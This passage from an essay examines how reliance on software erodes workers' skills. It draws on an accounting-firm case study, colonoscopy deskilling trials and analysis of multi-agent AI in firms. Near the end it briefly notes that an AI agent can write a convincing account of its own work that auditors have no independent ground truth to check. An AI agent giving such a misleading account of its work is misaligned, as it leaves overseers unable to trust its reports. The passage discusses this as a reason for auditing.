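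Users endorsed the software, conformed to it or undermined it. A manager who conforms may still disagree with the result, so decisions that usually match the software's results are poor evidence that managers find it accurate. Managers who undermine the software may be wrong to do so, since managers in the hiring study made worse choices when they went against a test's results.

Some employees also changed their behaviour to suit the software. If a score for leadership potential counted training courses, an ambitious employee might sign up for several. She might learn something, but the score would predict leadership less accurately, because it would partly measure who knew how it was calculated.

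| | Maritime trade firm | Bank | Talent management |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do | Audit the output, alter the algorithm and its data | Enter data, explain decisions, sell other products | Endorse, conform to or undermine the results |
| What the firm gained | Accuracy and a way to notice change | Speed, fewer defaults, consultants who need less training | Consistency and, for some users, clearer reasons |
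| What it gave up | Experts' time | Consultants' discretion and some control to a supplier | Room for judgement and, for some users, attention to context |

### How skills erode

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can undermine the people it depends on. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. They also expect operators to watch for faults and take over in an emergency. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but automation removes the daily practice that maintained that skill. Operators of a very reliable system hardly ever get to practise, so it may need more spending on training.

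*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe where staff had lost skills almost unnoticed. For seven years, its accountants had relied on a program for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how equipment and buildings lose value. When the firm withdrew the program to simplify its computer systems, experienced accountants discovered that they had forgotten how to do the work by hand.

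The work is difficult because a company can deduct the cost of the same machine at different rates in its accounts and its tax return. Suppose the machine costs €100,000. The company might deduct €10,000 a year for ten years in its accounts, but 25 per cent of the remaining value each year in its tax return, which is €25,000 in the first year, €18,750 in the second and about €14,060 in the third. After three years the tax deductions are about €27,800 ahead. An accountant has to know how large the gap should be, or it can hide a mistake made in the first year.

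The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly at the firm, between 2016 and 2020. They concluded that the skill had eroded through a loop:

1. Accountants relied on the program because it saved effort and usually worked.
2. Reliance made them and the firm complacent, meaning that they assumed all was well without checking.
3. They paid less attention to what the program was doing, to maintaining their own competence and to whether the results were right.
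4. Their skill declined, so they needed the program more.

One accountant recalled checking the results at "an approximate level only". The loop is hard to see from inside because worse checking can make the software seem more accurate. Suppose the program makes 20 errors a month. If accountants catch 80 per cent, they find 16 and miss four. If they later catch only 30 per cent, they find six and miss 14. A manager who counts the errors they report will see a fall from 16 to six and may conclude that the program needs less checking.

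Rinta-Kahila and colleagues compare the loop to drinking coffee instead of sleeping. Coffee relieves tiredness, which makes it easier to put off sleep and so increases the need for coffee. The accountants did recover their skill after the program was gone, mainly by doing the work. One found checking tax figures in a spreadsheet painstaking, but said it made the whole process clearer.

Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the program was introduced, so the study relies on their own recollections. Some of their difficulties may have come from the unfamiliar replacement system. The researchers found the problem by accident, while studying automation more generally. Firms are unlikely to disclose that their experts have lost skills, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

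People can get worse at checking an AI's output even when they stay busy. In *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, Pieper and Gleasure (2025) note that people inevitably learn from an AI while their employer expects them to correct it. An accountant who has learned what a plausible figure looks like from a program's own figures will tend to miss the program's errors. In the radiology department they studied, however, specialists and non-specialists used the AI differently, and this difference helped to produce better algorithms, knowledge and working routines. Having people with different training work with an AI may therefore slow the decline in checking.

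### Measurements of doctors with and without AI

Researchers have measured AI's effect on skill more directly in hospitals than in firms. During a colonoscopy, a doctor checks the bowel for polyps, some of which can become cancerous, while detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen. Researchers can then switch the software off and see how the doctor performs alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they began using AI in other procedures. The study had no control group,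 so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors in Norway work without AI, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
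|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the hospitals removed the AI, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio (the odds of finding a polyp afterwards divided by the odds before) was 0.93, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian result makes a large lasting loss less likely but does not rule one out.

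The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. They performed their colonoscopies over about two years, and the improvement that would normally occur in that time could have hidden some erosion of skill. Several also performed few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that explains why their results differed, doctors may watch the screen less carefully while they are used to the software's help, and recover when they have to manage alone. That would be reassuring about long-term skill, but if the software failed unexpectedly, doctors would see their first patients before they had readjusted.

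AI may also help people acquire a skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with detection software performed better in their later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors. Spotting polyps that software has outlined could be good practice in recognising them, whereas accountants are less likely to learn depreciation by watching a program fill in the total.

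### Which skills a firm needs to keep

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see skill erosion as a problem when people remain accountable for work that they no longer understand well enough to take over if the automation fails. They accept that people have always lost skills to technology, usually without harm. Few drivers of automatic cars need to change gear by hand, and a firm that kept practising every old method would have less time to learn new ones.

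A firm can decide whether its staff need to maintain a skill by comparing how long they would take to recover it with how long the firm could manage without it. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has seconds to take over, so the pilot must already have the skill. An accounting firm that plans to withdraw a program can retrain its staff for months beforehand, so it can let the skill lapse until then.

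Whether manual practice is worth paying for can depend on how much warning the firm would get before losing its program. As a rough example, suppose that having accountants practise by hand costs €4,000 a year and that the firm has a one in seven chance each year of losing the program. If the loss would come suddenly and cause €60,000 of delays and corrections, practice saves about €8,600 a year on average, which is more than it costs. If the firm would have enough notice to retrain everyone for €15,000, the average saving falls to about €2,100 a year, and practice is no longer worth paying for.

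Skills used for checking need separate treatment because the firm relies on them every day. If nobody can recognise a wrong depreciation figure, nobody will know when it is time to retrain. At least a few people must keep this skill unless the firm has another way to detect errors. Similarly, Main Finance does not need every consultant to be able to judge a loan, but it needs someone, at the bank or the supplier, who can tell when a rule such as the six-month residence requirement has stopped predicting repayment.

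The most efficient way to keep staff able to check an algorithm may be to have them audit it. If accountants work out 5 per cent of cases by hand before seeing the program's answer, they get practice and the firm gets independent answers to check the program against. The sample should include randomly chosen ordinary cases as well as difficult ones, because accountants need to know what a normal case looks like.

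Ruissalo, in *Transition to Human-AI Work*, describes a different compromise at a Finnish accounting company. Its AI predicts how to record each invoice and flags predictions below a set confidence threshold for accountants to check. Accountants can switch the AI off for a particular client or supplier. That gives them more control than the bank's consultants have, and the flagged cases keep them in practice on difficult invoices. The company would still need to audit some of the AI's high-confidence predictions. From 66 interviews over two years, Ruissalo concluded that the accountants' roles could change gradually and subtly. Managers who look for a sudden loss of jobs or skills might miss such changes.

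### AI agents in firms

Most of these studies concern software that does one job. Firms in 2026 also use groups of AI agents, where one agent might plan a task, another carry it out and a third review it. Managers sometimes organise the agents like a human team, with some acting as a manager or a committee.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that AI agents working together only partly resemble a human team. They divide work and hand it over as employees do, but they have no careers, loyalties or professional standards. Context, such as prompts, shared memory, records and permissions, holds their work together, and each handover can lose some of it. For example, a planning agent may have information that an employer's pay dates are unreliable but leave it out of the summary it passes on.

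Liu judges a group of agents by its collective efficiency,

*Q* × *P* / (1 + *λC*),

where *Q* is the quality of the work, *P* the probability of success, *C* the cost, including handovers and checking, and *λ* the weight given to cost. Suppose a single agent has a quality of 0.80, a success rate of 0.75 and a cost of 1, while a team of five has 0.85, 0.80 and 4. With *λ* at 0.1, the single agent scores 0.55 and the team 0.49, although the team does better work. With *λ* at 0.02, the team wins by 0.63 to 0.59. So a firm might reasonably use one agent to sort its post and several to review a major contract.

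Liu tested seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks, and recorded real language models repairing software, reviewing legal documents and doing similar work. Arrangements that imitated human organisations often did worse when they added handovers that lost information, discussions among agents that made the same errors, or more checking. Arrangements did better when agents shared a lasting record that people could inspect, or when they adapted to the task. These results come from simulations and test runs, so they show how such groups can fail but not how often they fail in firms.

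Evidence from inside firms is scarcer, and simple counts can mislead. Suppose a software firm finds that engineers had to help with 80 of every 100 code changes its AI agents made. That help would take about 13 hours in total if each of the 80 changes took an engineer ten minutes, but 160 hours if each took two hours. The firm could tell from the count that people were still involved in most changes, but not how much of the work they did or whether they caught many mistakes.

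It would also leave open what happens to engineers' skills. An engineer who steers an agent practises describing a problem and judging a solution, but may write little code. It is uncertain whether that is enough practice to keep her able to spot a subtle fault. The colonoscopy results cannot answer this, because detecting a polyp and understanding a program are very different tasks. A firm could find out by having engineers review code that contains known faults, sometimes without the agent's help, and repeating the test every few months.

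Agents need auditing as the maritime firm's algorithm did, and perhaps more. An agent can write a convincing account of its work, and an auditor who relies on that account has no independent ground truth. Altering an agent is easier in one respect, because a manager can change its instructions in ordinary language. But unless the firm runs its own model, a supplier can change the underlying model, which leaves the firm in a position similar to Main Finance's.

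The bank consultants had no influence over the software, but this is less likely to carry over to agents. The consultants could enter only what the form allowed, whereas an employee can give an agent extra facts or ask it to reconsider. Employees might then give reasons that someone can check later instead of falsifying entries, provided the firm records those reasons. A persuasive employee could also use this new influence to do favours.

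Losing a single program may matter less now, because an accounting firm could ask an agent to do the depreciation work its staff have forgotten how to do. But if the same model also handles the firm's invoices, payroll and tax returns, an outage would stop all of them at once. The firm would then need people who could do several jobs by hand, at least long enough to pay its clients' staff.
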